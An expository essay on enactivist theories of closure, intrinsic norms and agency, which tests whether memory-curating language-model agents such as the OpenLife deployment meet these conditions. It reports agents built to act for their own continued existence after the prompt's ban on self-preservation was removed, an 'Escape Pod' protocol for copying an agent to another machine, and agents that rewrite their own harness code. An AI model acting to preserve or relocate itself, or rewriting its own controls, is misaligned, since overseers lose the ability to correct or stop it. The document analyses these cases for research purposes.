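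The enzyme and the thermostat work through similar feedback loops, and engineers can describe both with the same mathematics. But the feedback doesn't explain why either exists. Mossio and Bich point out that this kind of regulation presupposes an organization, which it then helps to keep stable. The cell built the enzyme it contains, but the heated room didn't build its thermostat. A feedback loop can therefore be part of a closed system, but finding one isn't evidence of closure.

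Operational closure is easier to confuse with organizational closure, partly because the terms share a history. Rubin and colleagues trace "organizational closure" to Varela's writings of the late 1970s and note that Maturana and Varela respecified it as operational closure in 1987. Other authors have since used both terms in different ways. For example, López-Díaz and Gershenson treat organizational closure and Rosen's closure to efficient causation as descriptions of the same property, while Rubin and colleagues warn that the many kinds of closure in the literature don't all refer to the same thing.

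Bich distinguishes operational closure from organizational closure. A system is operationally closed if its components' operations form a closed network, so that everything the components do has effects inside the system. This leaves open where the components came from. The water cycle can be operationally closed, and so can a nervous system, in which the activity of neurons leads to more activity of neurons, directly or through the muscles and senses. But firing alone doesn't build a neuron, which needs ribosomes, enzymes and a supply of blood, all of which belong to the closure of the whole animal. An investigator can establish operational closure by following the effects of each part and finding that they stay within the network, but establishing organizational closure also requires tracing each part back to what produced it.

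## From closure to norms of one's own

Closure describes how the parts of a system depend on one another and includes no standard of good or bad. Enactivists nevertheless hold that a closed system has intrinsic norms, standards of better and worse that come from its own organization. A thermostat has only derived norms. If it lets a room cool to 5°C, it has failed only because someone wanted the room at 20°C, since the thermostat itself would last just as long in the cold.

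### The argument in steps

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, offer a compact argument from closure to norms. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A closed system exists only as long as its own activity keeps up the conditions it needs.
2. Some of its activity sustains those conditions, and some may undermine them.
3. The system's own organization settles which is which, so nobody outside has to choose a standard.
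4. There is therefore a better and a worse for the system itself.

If the bacterium has only lactose to feed on and stops making lactase, it can't replace its parts as they wear out. Mossio and colleagues write that a closed system "must" behave in a certain way because otherwise it would cease to exist, so the conditions of its existence are its norms.

The first step rules out rocks. A rock also has conditions of existence, since enough heat would melt it, but it does nothing to stay cool, so it can't succeed or fail at staying cool.

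The third step rules out thermostats. Mossio and Bich note that engineers define the goal of a feedback mechanism as the range within which it keeps some quantity. That definition covers a heated room and a warm-blooded animal equally well. It leaves out the difference the third step depends on, which is whether a designer picked the range or the system would die outside it.

Mossio and Bich also use closure to defend teleology, or explanation by purpose. They think it is legitimate to say that an animal has a heart because hearts pump blood. This means that yesterday's heartbeats helped keep alive the body that maintains the heart today, so the effect doesn't come before its cause.

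Most biologists would instead explain the heart's purpose by natural selection, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. Mossio and Bich object that this explanation concerns a lineage over many generations and takes for granted that each organism can keep itself alive. A trait that has stopped doing what selection favored it for still has that function on the selection account, but on the organizational account it only used to have it. And a new trait that already helps maintain the organism has a function on the organizational account before selection has had time to act. On the organizational account, a system's norms depend on how it works now and not on its history.

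### Functions and malfunctions

Once there is a standard for the whole system, its parts can do well or badly by it. Mossio and colleagues say that a trait has a function if it helps to maintain the system's organization, if that organization produces and maintains the trait, and if the system contains several structures that contribute in different ways. An animal clearly meets the last condition, so whether one of its traits has a function depends mostly on the first two.

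| Item | Helps to maintain the animal? | Does the animal produce and maintain it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart that pumps blood | Yes | Yes | Functional |
| Heart that has stopped pumping properly | No | Yes | Dysfunctional |
| Oxygen in the air | Yes | No | Useful, but not functional |
| Sound of the heartbeat, if nobody uses it | No | Yes | Side effect |

A part can have a function without being essential to life. People can live without sight, for example, though not without blood circulation. Mossio and colleagues explain this using the idea of a regime of self-maintenance, which is the particular way an individual maintains itself. A sighted person finds food and avoids obstacles by looking. If their eyes fail, they have to shift to another regime, because the eyes were indispensable to the old one, although not to survival.

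A candle flame has no functional parts, because all its components contribute to the same pattern. But the 2009 paper uses "closure" more loosely than the later definition and counts a flame as closed, so the argument above gives the flame a norm. Mossio and Bich accept the parallel conclusion that if flames really do constrain themselves, they have a minimal purpose of their own. Many people would take this as a sign that the argument is missing something.

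### Adaptivity

The argument also supplies only one norm, to keep existing, which a system either meets or doesn't. A bacterium in rich broth and one that is slowly starving both meet it, though the first is plainly doing better.

Andreas Weber and Varela argued in 2002 that self-production is enough to give an organism a perspective from which things matter to it. In a 2005 paper, *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo replied that it is not enough, because self-production settles only whether the organization survives an event. A cell might survive a near-fatal shock because its membrane is tough, without reacting to the shock any differently than to a harmless one. Di Paolo argued that for some conditions to be worse than others from the cell's own perspective, the cell also needs adaptivity. It has to register that it is nearing the limits of its survival and act to move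 away from them.

Suppose a cell dies when its energy reserve $R$ reaches zero. One cell has a reserve of 80 units and is losing 4 units a minute. Another has 20 units and is gaining 1 a minute. Both are alive, so they are equal by the all-or-nothing norm. An observer can work out that the first cell has only 20 minutes left at this rate, but the observer is making that comparison, not the cell. The first cell is adaptive if the falling reserve itself triggers a change, such as swimming elsewhere or shutting down energy-intensive reactions, that turns $dR/dt$ from negative to positive before $R$ reaches zero.

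This allows norms to come in degrees. Hunger and fatigue can be bad for an organism well before they kill it, because the organism already responds to them as steps toward a limit. It also excludes the flame, which shrinks as the wax runs out and has no means of finding more.

A thermostat also detects trends and corrects them, but its existence doesn't depend on the temperature it corrects. Adaptivity therefore has to be added to closure and can't replace it.

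What counts as registering a limit is less clear. When a cell runs short of fuel, its reactions slow down only because they have less material to work on, and this can prolong the cell's life without any response from it. In their 2015 book *Biological Autonomy*, Moreno and Mossio distinguish the processes that make up an organism from a second level of processes that regulate them. Requiring this second level would exclude the passive slowing, but adaptivity would then depend on how an investigator separates the two levels.

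### Precariousness

Later enactivists, including Di Paolo, also required that the parts be precarious, meaning that they would decay or stop if the rest of the system no longer kept them going.

The argument requires precariousness as well as closure, because without precariousness a system could maintain itself and have nothing to lose by stopping. For example, two pumps that supply each other with cooling water form a loop, since each depends on the other. If a reserve tank opens whenever one pump fails, the loop still runs, but neither pump needs it to survive, and the system no longer exists only through its own activity.

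Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three types of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. Roughly, a whole system can fall apart, a single process can stop without the others, and a physical system far from equilibrium runs down without a supply of energy. They illustrate all three with a glider from the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either live or dead. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbors are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live squares that re-forms every four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

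Each part of the glider depends on the others, because a live square on its own dies at the next step. The glider as a whole is also fragile, since losing one square can destroy it. In one phase, it has three live squares in its bottom row, one in the row above and one at the top. If the top square is removed, the remaining four become a ring of six after three steps, and the ring never moves. The grid contains no physical energy, so it can represent thermodynamic fragility only by analogy.

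A glider also shows that a system can be precarious without being adaptive. When another pattern lies in its path, the glider keeps moving toward it exactly as before.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), use these ideas to say what an agent is. Here "agent" has a more demanding sense than in computing. They criticize standard definitions, such as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, for relying on terms like "perceive" and "act" that need explaining themselves. They propose three conditions:

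- **Individuality:** the system defines itself as an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates this activity in relation to norms.

A bacterium that swims toward sugar is the enactivists' favorite example. *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off again in a random direction. It is too small to compare the sugar at its two ends reliably, so it compares the present concentration with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, it delays the next tumble.

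Suppose a bacterium swims at 20 micrometers a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds when they lead toward more sugar and 1 second when they lead away. One run each way takes it 30 micrometers toward the sugar and 20 away. Although it never chooses a direction, it gets 10 micrometers closer in 2.5 seconds, ignoring the time spent tumbling, or about two of its own lengths every second.

The cell meets the individuality condition because its metabolism builds the membrane and the machinery that separate it from the water. Barandiaran and colleagues contrast this with a "workplace system" of a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp, which is one system only because someone finds it convenient to group them. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, they add that not every individual can get its identity from an observer, because the observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

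Asymmetry distinguishes swimming from drifting, in which a current might carry the bacterium to the same sugar without the bacterium doing anything. For Barandiaran and colleagues, an interaction is asymmetrical when the system modulates its own exchange with the environment, as the bacterium does by delaying a tumble. The system doesn't have to supply the energy for its actions. A gliding bird gets nearly all of its energy from the wind, but it modulates the exchange by steering with slight movements of its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues also find it insufficient to check statistically whether changes inside the system reliably precede changes outside it, partly because the usual measures work poorly on systems whose behavior keeps changing.

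The bacterium meets the normativity condition because sugar helps it keep existing. This makes mistakes possible. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in the 1960s that *E. coli* also swims toward some chemicals that it can't use as food. The swimming machinery works perfectly, but the trip is a waste by the standard of the cell's own upkeep. Without that standard, the trip wouldn't be an error. The condition also excludes a Parkinson's tremor, which comes from the person's own body but isn't something the person regulates to meet a norm.

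Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that none of the three conditions mentions life, and considers whether groups, or people combined with machines, could meet them. Barandiaran and colleagues took their model from simple cells but say that agency isn't restricted to living organisms. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still ties agency to self-maintaining organization. On this account, norms play the role in autonomous systems far from equilibrium that laws play in the rest of nature, and goals take the place of equilibria.

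### Whether a condition of existence is a norm

Philosophers often point out that an "ought" doesn't follow from an "is". Even if a closed system will fall apart unless it acts in a certain way, it doesn't follow that the system ought to act that way, or that falling apart would be bad.

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, raise a version of this objection against enactivism. They compare it with Maturana's version of the older theory of autopoiesis. Both theories describe organisms as circular systems in constant exchange with their surroundings. Enactivists conclude that organisms have purposes and norms, whereas Maturana treated organisms like any other natural phenomenon, with no goals and nothing that is good or bad for them. Villalobos and Ward observe that a candle flame needs oxygen to keep burning, but that we don't say it values oxygen.

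Maturana may have missed an implication of his own theory, so the disagreement doesn't prove that enactivists are wrong. But they do need to name the extra step that takes them from closure to norms. According to Villalobos and Ward, much of that step comes from Jonas, who argued that we know life from the inside. We experience our own lives as having purposes, and since other organisms are alive as we are, we have no reason to assume that their lives lack purposes. This argument rests on our experience rather than on closure, and it would be hard to extend to anything that isn't alive.

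Mossio and colleagues can give a more modest answer. In their account, a norm is a condition of existence, not a moral duty. Saying that lactase is good for the bacterium means that lactase contributes to the activity the bacterium needs to exist. A doctor can agree that an antibiotic is bad for the bacteria in a patient's lungs and prescribe it for that reason.

This answers the moral form of the objection. The word "norm" is still useful, even if someone could complain that it is now just another name for "condition of existence", because we can use it to distinguish a working heart from a failing one, or a useful swim from a wasted one, without consulting anyone's preferences.

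It is harder to explain why continued existence should be the only standard. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. If a salmon's own survival were the only standard, spawning would count as harmful. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive organs have no function for the individual that has them. They suggest that the organs have a function in a larger system made up of successive generations, but say that nobody has yet worked out the theory of such systems. So closure may give an organism one norm of its own without giving it all the norms that biologists recognize.

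### Gas leaks and panic attacks

The philosopher Justin Garson objects that the theory applies to too much. In Garson's simplified version, a trait has a function if what it does helps the trait persist. Garson imagines a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it. The leak helps to prolong itself, but we wouldn't say that it has the function of knocking out scientists, or that a repair would be bad for it. Panic disorder also keeps itself going, since each attack makes a person more anxious, which makes another attack more likely. Yet doctors regard the disorder as a malfunction.

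The stricter definition of closure can deal with both cases. Escaping gas neither makes nor repairs the hole in the pipe, so the two don't maintain each other. The nerves and glands involved in a panic attack belong to a closed system, but only the largest closed set counts, and that is the whole person. The standard is therefore the person's upkeep, which the attacks disrupt.

Critics can, however, keep answering new conditions with new cases. A different defense treats closure as a guide to building models rather than a definition of life or function. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can't be fully general, realistic and precise at once. The theory of closure is very general, so it is bound to fit some odd cases, and on this defense biologists should judge it by the research it leads to. Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto, for example, used it to study how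 breast cells grow in a three-dimensional gel. They listed the constraints on the cells, including mechanical forces and the supply of nutrients, and could then vary them to see what each contributed.

That is a reasonable way to defend a research program, but it weakens the argument for norms. A useful model can still distort what it represents. If closure is only a helpful way to model a cell, then "better for the cell" may also be only a feature of the model, and a researcher who found it helpful to model the gas leak as closed would get norms for the leak too. The third step of the argument, that the system's organization sets the standard without help from an observer, is true only if closure is a real feature of some systems and not of others. A defender of intrinsic norms therefore still needs the stricter definition to exclude the lifeless cases.

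### Nave on precarious machines

In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) is sympathetic to the enactivist project but argues that its usual definition of autonomy doesn't distinguish organisms from machines. That definition requires operational closure among precarious processes but doesn't specify where the system's parts came from.

Nave's example is the control center of Britain's electricity network. It monitors millions of sensors and keeps the voltage at 400 kilovolts across some 5,000 miles of power lines. When demand rises, it draws on reserves such as the Dinorwig power station in Wales, which generates power by releasing stored water. Artificial intelligence helps forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. The center itself runs on electricity, so if it failed to balance supply and demand and caused a blackout, it would stop regulating the network once its backup generators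 ran out. Its processes therefore depend on their own success and are precarious.

Nave thinks it would still be wrong to say the center cares about the voltage. A blackout stops the center's activity but leaves it physically intact, whereas the parts of a cell themselves depend on the cell's activity.

| | Control center | Living cell |
|---|---|---|
| What stops without energy | Monitoring and regulation | Metabolism and repair |
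| What happens to the parts | Wires and transistors remain | Enzymes and membrane break down |
| What happens when energy returns | It resumes as before | It can't recover once too much has decayed |

Nave replaces closure among precarious processes with the closure of constraints that Montévil, Mossio and Moreno developed, in which activity also rebuilds the structures that channel it. Such a system has to keep finding energy or it stops existing. Nave argues that only such a system has its own existence as the goal of its operations, but doesn't expect this to persuade people who think subjectivity is nothing more than atoms in motion.

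Some organisms fit the contrast badly. A bacterial spore can sit for years with almost no metabolism and then start growing again, much as the control center resumes after a blackout. Machines also decay, since copper corrodes and transistors fail. The speed of decay therefore doesn't reliably separate organisms from machines. Nave's proposal holds up better if the test is whether the system's activity makes its parts. A living cell builds the spore, which goes back to making enzymes and membrane once it germinates, while a control center can run for decades without making any transistors.

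## Testing the memory loop for closure

*OpenLife* describes a system that Atsushi Masumori and four colleagues built to find out whether language-model agents could act for their own continued existence on the open internet, where they would have to deal with strangers and earn money. Most other agents that curate their memory exist to do someone else's work, so if curating a memory can ever amount to self-maintenance, OpenLife is a good place to look for it.

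### How OpenLife works

OpenLife runs on OpenClaw. It keeps OpenClaw's `SOUL.md` and `IDENTITY.md` files, which load in every session. It also keeps the "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at intervals even if nobody has sent it a message. The researchers added a long-term memory and background programs that run even while the agent is idle.

The lowest layer of OpenLife's memory is a graph. Each node holds a short statement about an event, a fact, a procedure or the agent itself, and each link records how two statements relate, such as one event causing another. A language model reads the statements and judges whether they relate, in what way and how strongly, whereas many memory graphs strengthen a link when two items often appear together. OpenLife can therefore link submitting a piece of work to its later rejection even if the two entries share few words. After about ten weeks,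 the main connected part of the graph belonging to sami, the first agent, had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links.

The researchers tested this graph on twelve questions about sami's history. A judge model, which didn't know which method had produced each answer, rated the graph's answers 2.53 out of 3 for relevance. Answers from a method that gave the model an index of the whole memory scored 2.36. That gap means little with only twelve questions, but the graph used far fewer tokens per question, 721 compared with 20,226 for the index.

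OpenLife uses the graph to build records of what the agent did and what resulted, then uses those records to build a few short files. POLICY covers how to act, and SOUL and IDENTITY cover who the agent is. One background program has a language model appraise recent actions in words. Another revises POLICY, but only when the same lesson recurs across several episodes. An "insight" program looks for patterns in the memory and proposes edits to SOUL and IDENTITY. The files load each time the agent wakes, so text from earlier sessions shapes what it does and writes next. In a blog post, *three signs on the same cliff*, sami calls this "losing memory and rebuilding from files".

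Masumori and colleagues treat the background programs as parts of the agent, not as separate editors. This is the fairer view to use in a test for closure because it gives OpenLife a better chance of passing.

### Twelve weeks of earning a living

Six agents ran for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026. Two used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and one used Gemma 4, a small model running locally. Every model call drew on a budget, and the researchers treated running out of it as death.

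At first, a timer woke Sami every five minutes. It woke dozens of times a night, at a few cents each, and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, Sami chose its name and rewrote its SOUL file around the message "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here." The agents could later set the interval themselves.

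None of the agents earned enough to support itself. The researchers first supplied a fixed balance of $600, which ran out before any agent had earned enough to continue. From 9 May they paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of sami's essays. This was the first money that an agent had earned without an assigned task.

Several things make the agents' behavior hard to interpret. OpenClaw's standard prompt describes the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and instructs it not to pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed this wording and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also relabeled the two sides of its transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Activity that didn't follow a recent message then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues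 acknowledge that they can't separate emergent behavior from behavior suggested by the new wording. People also opened accounts for the agents, repaired failures and added features during the run, often at the agents' request. The agents could also find out that they were part of an artificial-life experiment.

The deployment therefore can't show that language-model agents try to preserve themselves when nobody encourages it. That matters less for closure, which concerns how a system's parts depend on one another, not what prompted its behavior. The human repairs do matter, because the agent didn't maintain the parts that people had to fix. The researchers write that "we claim neither closure nor autopoiesis".

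### The parts and what maintains them

To check for closure, we can take each part that OpenLife's curation needs and ask whether the curation helps to maintain it in return.

| Part | Does curation depend on it? | Does curation maintain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes: the model writes and judges the edits | No: companies trained them, and using them doesn't change them |
| Harness | Yes: it loads the files and saves the edits | Slightly: agents set their own timers and add scripts, but people repair it |
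| Hardware | Yes: it runs the model and stores the files | No: people supply it |
| Editing instructions | Yes: they guide what the model changes | Partly: OpenLife revises POLICY, but the researchers designed the programs that do so |
| Identity file | Yes: it loads at every waking | Yes |
| Memory entries | Yes: proposed edits come from patterns in them | Yes |
| Budget | Yes: each model call costs money | Barely: $5 in twelve weeks |

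Curation needs everything on the list, but what it maintains is mostly text.

Unlike the other parts, the budget is something the agent uses up. That makes it more like the glucose an animal burns than a constraint, which has to come through a process unchanged. The constraints would be whatever keeps bringing in money, such as Sami's book, which is still on sale after a customer buys a copy. An agent that maintained a catalogue of such works and covered its running costs with the income would have a loop through its budget, much as an animal's gut helps provide the energy that maintains the gut. OpenLife's agents had the beginnings of such a loop, but it came nowhere near supporting them.

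That leaves the text, which can be a constraint over one period and a product over another, because Montévil and Mossio define constraints relative to a time scale. Suppose a session lasts ten minutes. The identity file loads at the start, influences what the model writes, and is the same at the end. Tallam's experiment with edited self-descriptions showed how much difference such a file can make. Over those ten minutes, the file is a constraint because it changes the outcome and the process leaves it unchanged. Over several weeks, the same file is a product, because earlier sessions wrote it. Lactase in a bacterium is also both a constraint and a product, depending on the time scale.

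Montévil and Mossio's definition does not exclude a stored file for being text. They had flows of matter and energy in mind rather than documents, but a file is a physical pattern, and loading it changes the electrical activity of a chip.

### Two lines that preserve each other

Closure needs at least two constraints that depend on each other. In a memory loop, these have to be text that guides how the agent edits its files, which rules out most memory entries. A note that a customer prefers phone calls, for example, affects how the agent treats that customer but not how it edits its files.

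As a very small example, suppose an agent periodically rewrites two files from scratch, a policy and a self-description, and the model tends to drop anything it isn't told to keep. The policy contains the rule "When rewriting the self-description, keep its commitments." The self-description contains the commitment "I never drop the policy's rule about commitments."

When the agent rewrites the self-description, the rule is in its context window and doesn't change. Because of the rule, the new version includes the commitment. When the agent rewrites the policy, the commitment is in the window and doesn't change. Because of the commitment, the new version includes the rule. With an arrow for "helps to produce",

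$$\text{rule} \Rightarrow \text{commitment} \Rightarrow \text{rule}$$

If someone deletes the rule, the next rewrite of the self-description drops the commitment, and then nothing prompts the model to bring the rule back. Deleting the commitment first has the same result.

Each line depends on and supports the other, and the pair can't be split into two smaller closed sets. Closure also requires a mix of faster and slower constraints. If rewriting the self-description takes two minutes and rewriting the policy takes ten, the rule governs the two-minute rewrite and is produced by the ten-minute one, while the commitment governs the ten-minute rewrite and is produced by the two-minute one. The pair therefore passes the test, with the weights, harness and hardware supporting it from outside the set.

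The pair is closed only on a fairly generous reading, because it is unclear whether the stored commitment depends directly on the rule. The harness saves the commitment to disk after the model writes it. If saving counts as a separate step, the stored line depends directly on the harness and only indirectly on the rule. One could reply that saving merely copies wording the model has already produced. One could also group the rule and the harness into a single constraint, as Montévil and Mossio allow for constraints that act in succession, but the group would then include software that neither line maintains.

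Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents contain such pairs. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that a diagram of dependencies identifies only candidates, which researchers have to test by intervening in the actual system. Here, researchers could delete the rule in half of the runs and compare how often the commitment survives the next few rewrites with and without it. If it survived just as often without the rule, the model would be keeping it because of a general tendency that comes from the weights, and the loop would exist only in the diagram. Masumori and colleagues report no experiment of this kind.

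OpenLife has a longer loop that could work similarly. POLICY guides actions, actions leave entries in the memory, and patterns in the memory lead to edits of SOUL. Those edits may influence how the model appraises its actions and so revises POLICY. This loop would be more interesting than two lines of text with no other use. It would also be looser, because many things besides the files affect what happens when an agent posts an essay or answers an email.

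Even a clear case of closure would not be enough to show that a system is an organism or an agent in the biological sense. Montévil and Mossio say that every organism realizes closure but that not everything with closure is an organism. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish a system that regenerates its own constraints from a biological agent, which also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings based on what may happen next. The rule and the commitment do not make such adjustments.

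### Text that goes stale but doesn't decay

A more basic difference between the two lines and the parts of a cell is that only the agent's own rewriting threatens the lines. If the agent stopped editing, both would stay on the disk unchanged. Enzymes fall apart whatever the cell does, so a cell that stops rebuilding them loses them. In the two-file example, the upkeep only prevents damage that the upkeep itself would cause. The lines depend on each other to be rewritten, but they aren't precarious in the enactivists' sense, which requires that they would decay without the rest of the system.

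Disks eventually fail, and editing a file doesn't repair them. OpenLife's agents came closer to addressing this when they devised what they called an Escape Pod protocol. If an agent's host computer fails and the other agents agree that it has failed, an encrypted copy of the agent may move to another machine. That would be upkeep against a real physical threat, but Masumori and colleagues don't report that any agent has needed it, and someone still has to provide the other working machine.

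A defender of the comparison might say that text decays too, because notes go out of date. To keep its store useful, an agent has to notice when a new remark undermines an old note. In May 2026, the best model Chao and colleagues tested correctly handled 55.2% of their questions about outdated memories. Newer models may do better, but keeping notes current takes continual work.

Going stale is different from decaying, though. A worn-out enzyme stops speeding up its reaction, but a stale note causes trouble because it still influences the model as strongly as it did when the agent wrote it. The nearest biological parallel is a bacterium that still has plenty of working lactase after the lactose has run out. Like the note, the enzyme is intact as a constraint, but a change in the environment has made it useless.

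Updating a stale note therefore resembles the way a cell adjusts its enzymes to its food supply. The similarity lies in adaptivity, a system's capacity to respond as it nears the limits of its survival. But a cell must also keep replacing its enzymes, whereas an agent's notes stay intact even if it neglects them for a year.

### What happens when a part goes missing

Removing parts is a useful test of mutual dependence. If a bacterium loses its RNA polymerase, it can't make new messenger RNA, so it can't make new proteins, and soon everything else wears out too.

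If someone deletes an agent's whole memory store, the agent loses its history, its policy and its account of who it is. The next session still starts on schedule, and the agent can begin a new store.

The reverse test has a similar outcome. If someone shuts down the harness, the files stay on the disk, and a new harness can load them a month later. Montévil and Mossio note that taking a computer apart doesn't make its components disintegrate, whereas the parts of an organism exist only as long as the whole does.

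This suggests that the dependence between the store and the rest of the agent runs mostly one way. The weights, harness and hardware make curation possible, and curation changes what they are used for but doesn't keep them in existence. An OpenLife agent can extend its own life by waking less often, which makes its budget last longer. But saving money reduces what the agent takes from others without producing any of the machinery it runs on.

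Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that this follows from how computers work. Engineers keep software as separate as possible from hardware so that one machine can run any program. A cell has no such separation. Its genes specify enzymes, which fold into shape in the cell's regulated interior and then read and copy the genes. Jaeger concludes that an organism builds its own constraints out of earlier ones, while a program's instructions and computing environment are fixed from outside.

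The claim about the computing environment still holds for nearly all agents, but the claim about instructions needs revising because some agents now rewrite the software they run on.

### Agents that rebuild their own harness

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists several systems that modify more than their memories. Two of them, Gödel Agent and SICA, edit the code that controls how they run. In such a system, each round of improvement produces a changed agent, which then carries out the next round.

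*Hyperagents* (2026) explains why this works well for programming. In an earlier system, the DGM, a coding agent edits its own code, and the improved version makes the next edit. Since editing code is a coding task, getting better at coding also makes the agent better at improving itself. Getting better at poetry wouldn't have this effect, because it wouldn't help an agent edit its code. The same restriction applied to the two files, where only text about editing could belong to the loop.

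*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) goes further and describes an agent whose software produces almost all of its own parts. The design follows one for a self-reproducing machine that the mathematician John von Neumann presented in 1948. A constructor builds whatever a written description specifies. A copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. A controller has the constructor build a new machine and the copier put a copy of the description inside it, then starts the new machine.

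In Dalek all of these are programs, and the description covers the constructor, the copier, the controller and the runtime, which enforces the machine's rules. A language model writes new components, and a compiler accepts those that pass its checks. One generation can therefore build a successor with revised versions of every component, including those that will build the next successor.

This comes much closer to closure than two lines in a pair of files, because the constructor builds the next copier and the copier supplies the description that the next constructor follows. For such a system, the harness row of the table would change from "slightly" to nearly "yes". For an agent that trained its own weights on its own records, the first row would change too.

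Xie also requires everything that affects a property claimed for the machine to count as part of either the machine or its host. Dalek's host runs programs and provides storage and a network connection, and the language model answers from a remote computer. Under the same rule, the researchers who paid OpenLife's allowance and repaired its failures would count as part of its host.

Even Dalek differs from a cell in two ways. Its programs don't wear out, so it can replace its parts but doesn't have to. And even if a program rewrites all of its own software, that doesn't produce chips or electricity.

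### Organisms also depend on things they don't make

An agent should not fail the test only because it needs a data center. No animal makes the oxygen it breathes or the ground it walks on, and a hermit crab realizes closure even though a snail made its shell. The result therefore depends on whether the rows marked "yes" in the table contain a closed set, and the "no" in several other rows doesn't settle it alone.

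The reply removes a bad objection, but it supports the case for the agent less than it first appears to. An animal takes in oxygen, but the machinery that uses it, from the lungs to the enzymes, is the animal's own. The crab likewise moves its borrowed shell with its own muscles and nerves. An agent borrows nearly all of its machinery. The weights, harness and hardware do the work, and the agent maintains the text that directs them. A virus may be a better comparison than a crab, because its genes specify new virus particles but the infected cell's ribosomes build the proteins.

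Counting the data center as part of the agent would not make the agent itself closed. We would then also have to include the technicians, power companies and chip factories that maintain the data center, and the customers who pay for it all. These may well support one another, but Montévil and Mossio attribute closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints. If anything here were closed, it would be a section of the economy, and the agent would be a small component of it, as an enzyme is of a cell.

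### Barandiaran and Almendros on language models

Enactivists require more of an agent than closure. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the full definition that Barandiaran helped write in 2009, which requires individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. They focus on ChatGPT but also discuss models with tools and external memory. They conclude that language models clearly fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third.

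Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model fails the individuality condition because people built it and keep it running. They also find it hard to say which thing the individual would be. It might be the text the model is processing, the network of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the text is about. They add that a language model isn't directly affected by its own activity.

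With a memory store, OpenLife's agents are affected by what they do, because their actions leave entries that shape later sessions. They also grew easier to tell apart. Masumori and colleagues measured how distinctly each agent's texts clustered, counting only texts it produced on its own initiative. The clusters hardly differed in early April, were most distinct in mid-May and stayed well above the starting level after that. The weights didn't change over those weeks, so the growing differences must have come from something else, such as the agents' memories and circumstances. But two diaries can differ on every page without either sustaining itself, so being distinctive isn't enough to meet the enactivist condition.

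On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model is never at risk of disintegrating if it performs badly, and that its goals come from outside. Training adjusts the model to reduce a measure of error that the model didn't choose. They also say that a model can often find mistakes in its answer when asked, but doesn't notice them otherwise. This observation is out of date, because coding agents now run tests, read the errors and correct their work without a person stepping in. Their main argument doesn't depend on it, though, since an agent can be very good at detecting errors by a standard that someone else supplied.

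The third condition requires the system to be an active source of its interactions with the world. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a plain language model as reactive, because a prompt sets it going and it rolls downhill to an answer. They compare it to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. But they concede that each token a model writes becomes input for the next, and that systems with added memory and tools can partly escape their reactive nature "by rewriting the landscape they roll through".

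The phrase describes memory curation well. When an agent edits its policy file, it changes how it will respond to later prompts. OpenLife's agents could also change how often they woke up. By June, most of their messages on Discord, the chat service they shared with the researchers, came without a prompt in the previous fifteen minutes. A timer still starts each session, but animals also have internal clocks, and the condition doesn't require every action to happen without a trigger.

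Barandiaran and Almendros don't think this is enough. In their view, a system is the source of an action only if it regulates its behavior by norms that come from its own upkeep. They give the example of a nurse whose actions serve a hospital patient's needs but aren't the patient's own. The allowance that kept OpenLife running was help of this kind. On their account, a system that reshapes its landscape but lacks individuality and norms of its own falls short of being an agent.

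Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, repeat the verdict for current systems. They mention OpenClaw, note-taking and memory that adapts to a user, but still classify language models as "non-autonomous". They focus on how people converse with these systems and refer to the earlier paper for the verdict. They don't examine what happens when an agent edits the text that will guide its next edit. They therefore leave the case of the two files open, although the objection that people keep the whole system running would apply to it too.

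### A looser "autopoietic closure"

Writers on AI sometimes use the vocabulary of self-production for something much easier to achieve. Tallam says that an agent reaches "autopoietic closure" when its outputs become part of the data that reshapes the system they came from, so that behavior produces identity, which produces more behavior.

Tallam divides an agent into five layers: its original training, the later training that shapes its conduct, its self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. Editing the self-description changes the model's instructions, while changing the weights affects how the model interprets them. Tallam thinks the loop matters most when it reaches the weights, for example when an agent trains on records it selected.

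This is a loop of influence, closer to what Bich calls operational closure, in which the effects of a system's activity stay within the system. No part has to produce or repair another, so a single file that an agent rewrote every night could qualify.

The two ideas also address different concerns. Theorists of biology use closure to explain how a system can last while matter and energy flow through it. Tallam worries that an agent that learns mostly from material it chose itself will grow more consistent while receiving less correction from the outside world. The hospital-records agent that copied its own stored mistakes was in this kind of loop. The agent in Tallam's experiment may also have been in one, since it kept about 0.68 of its changed style after the original self-description was restored.

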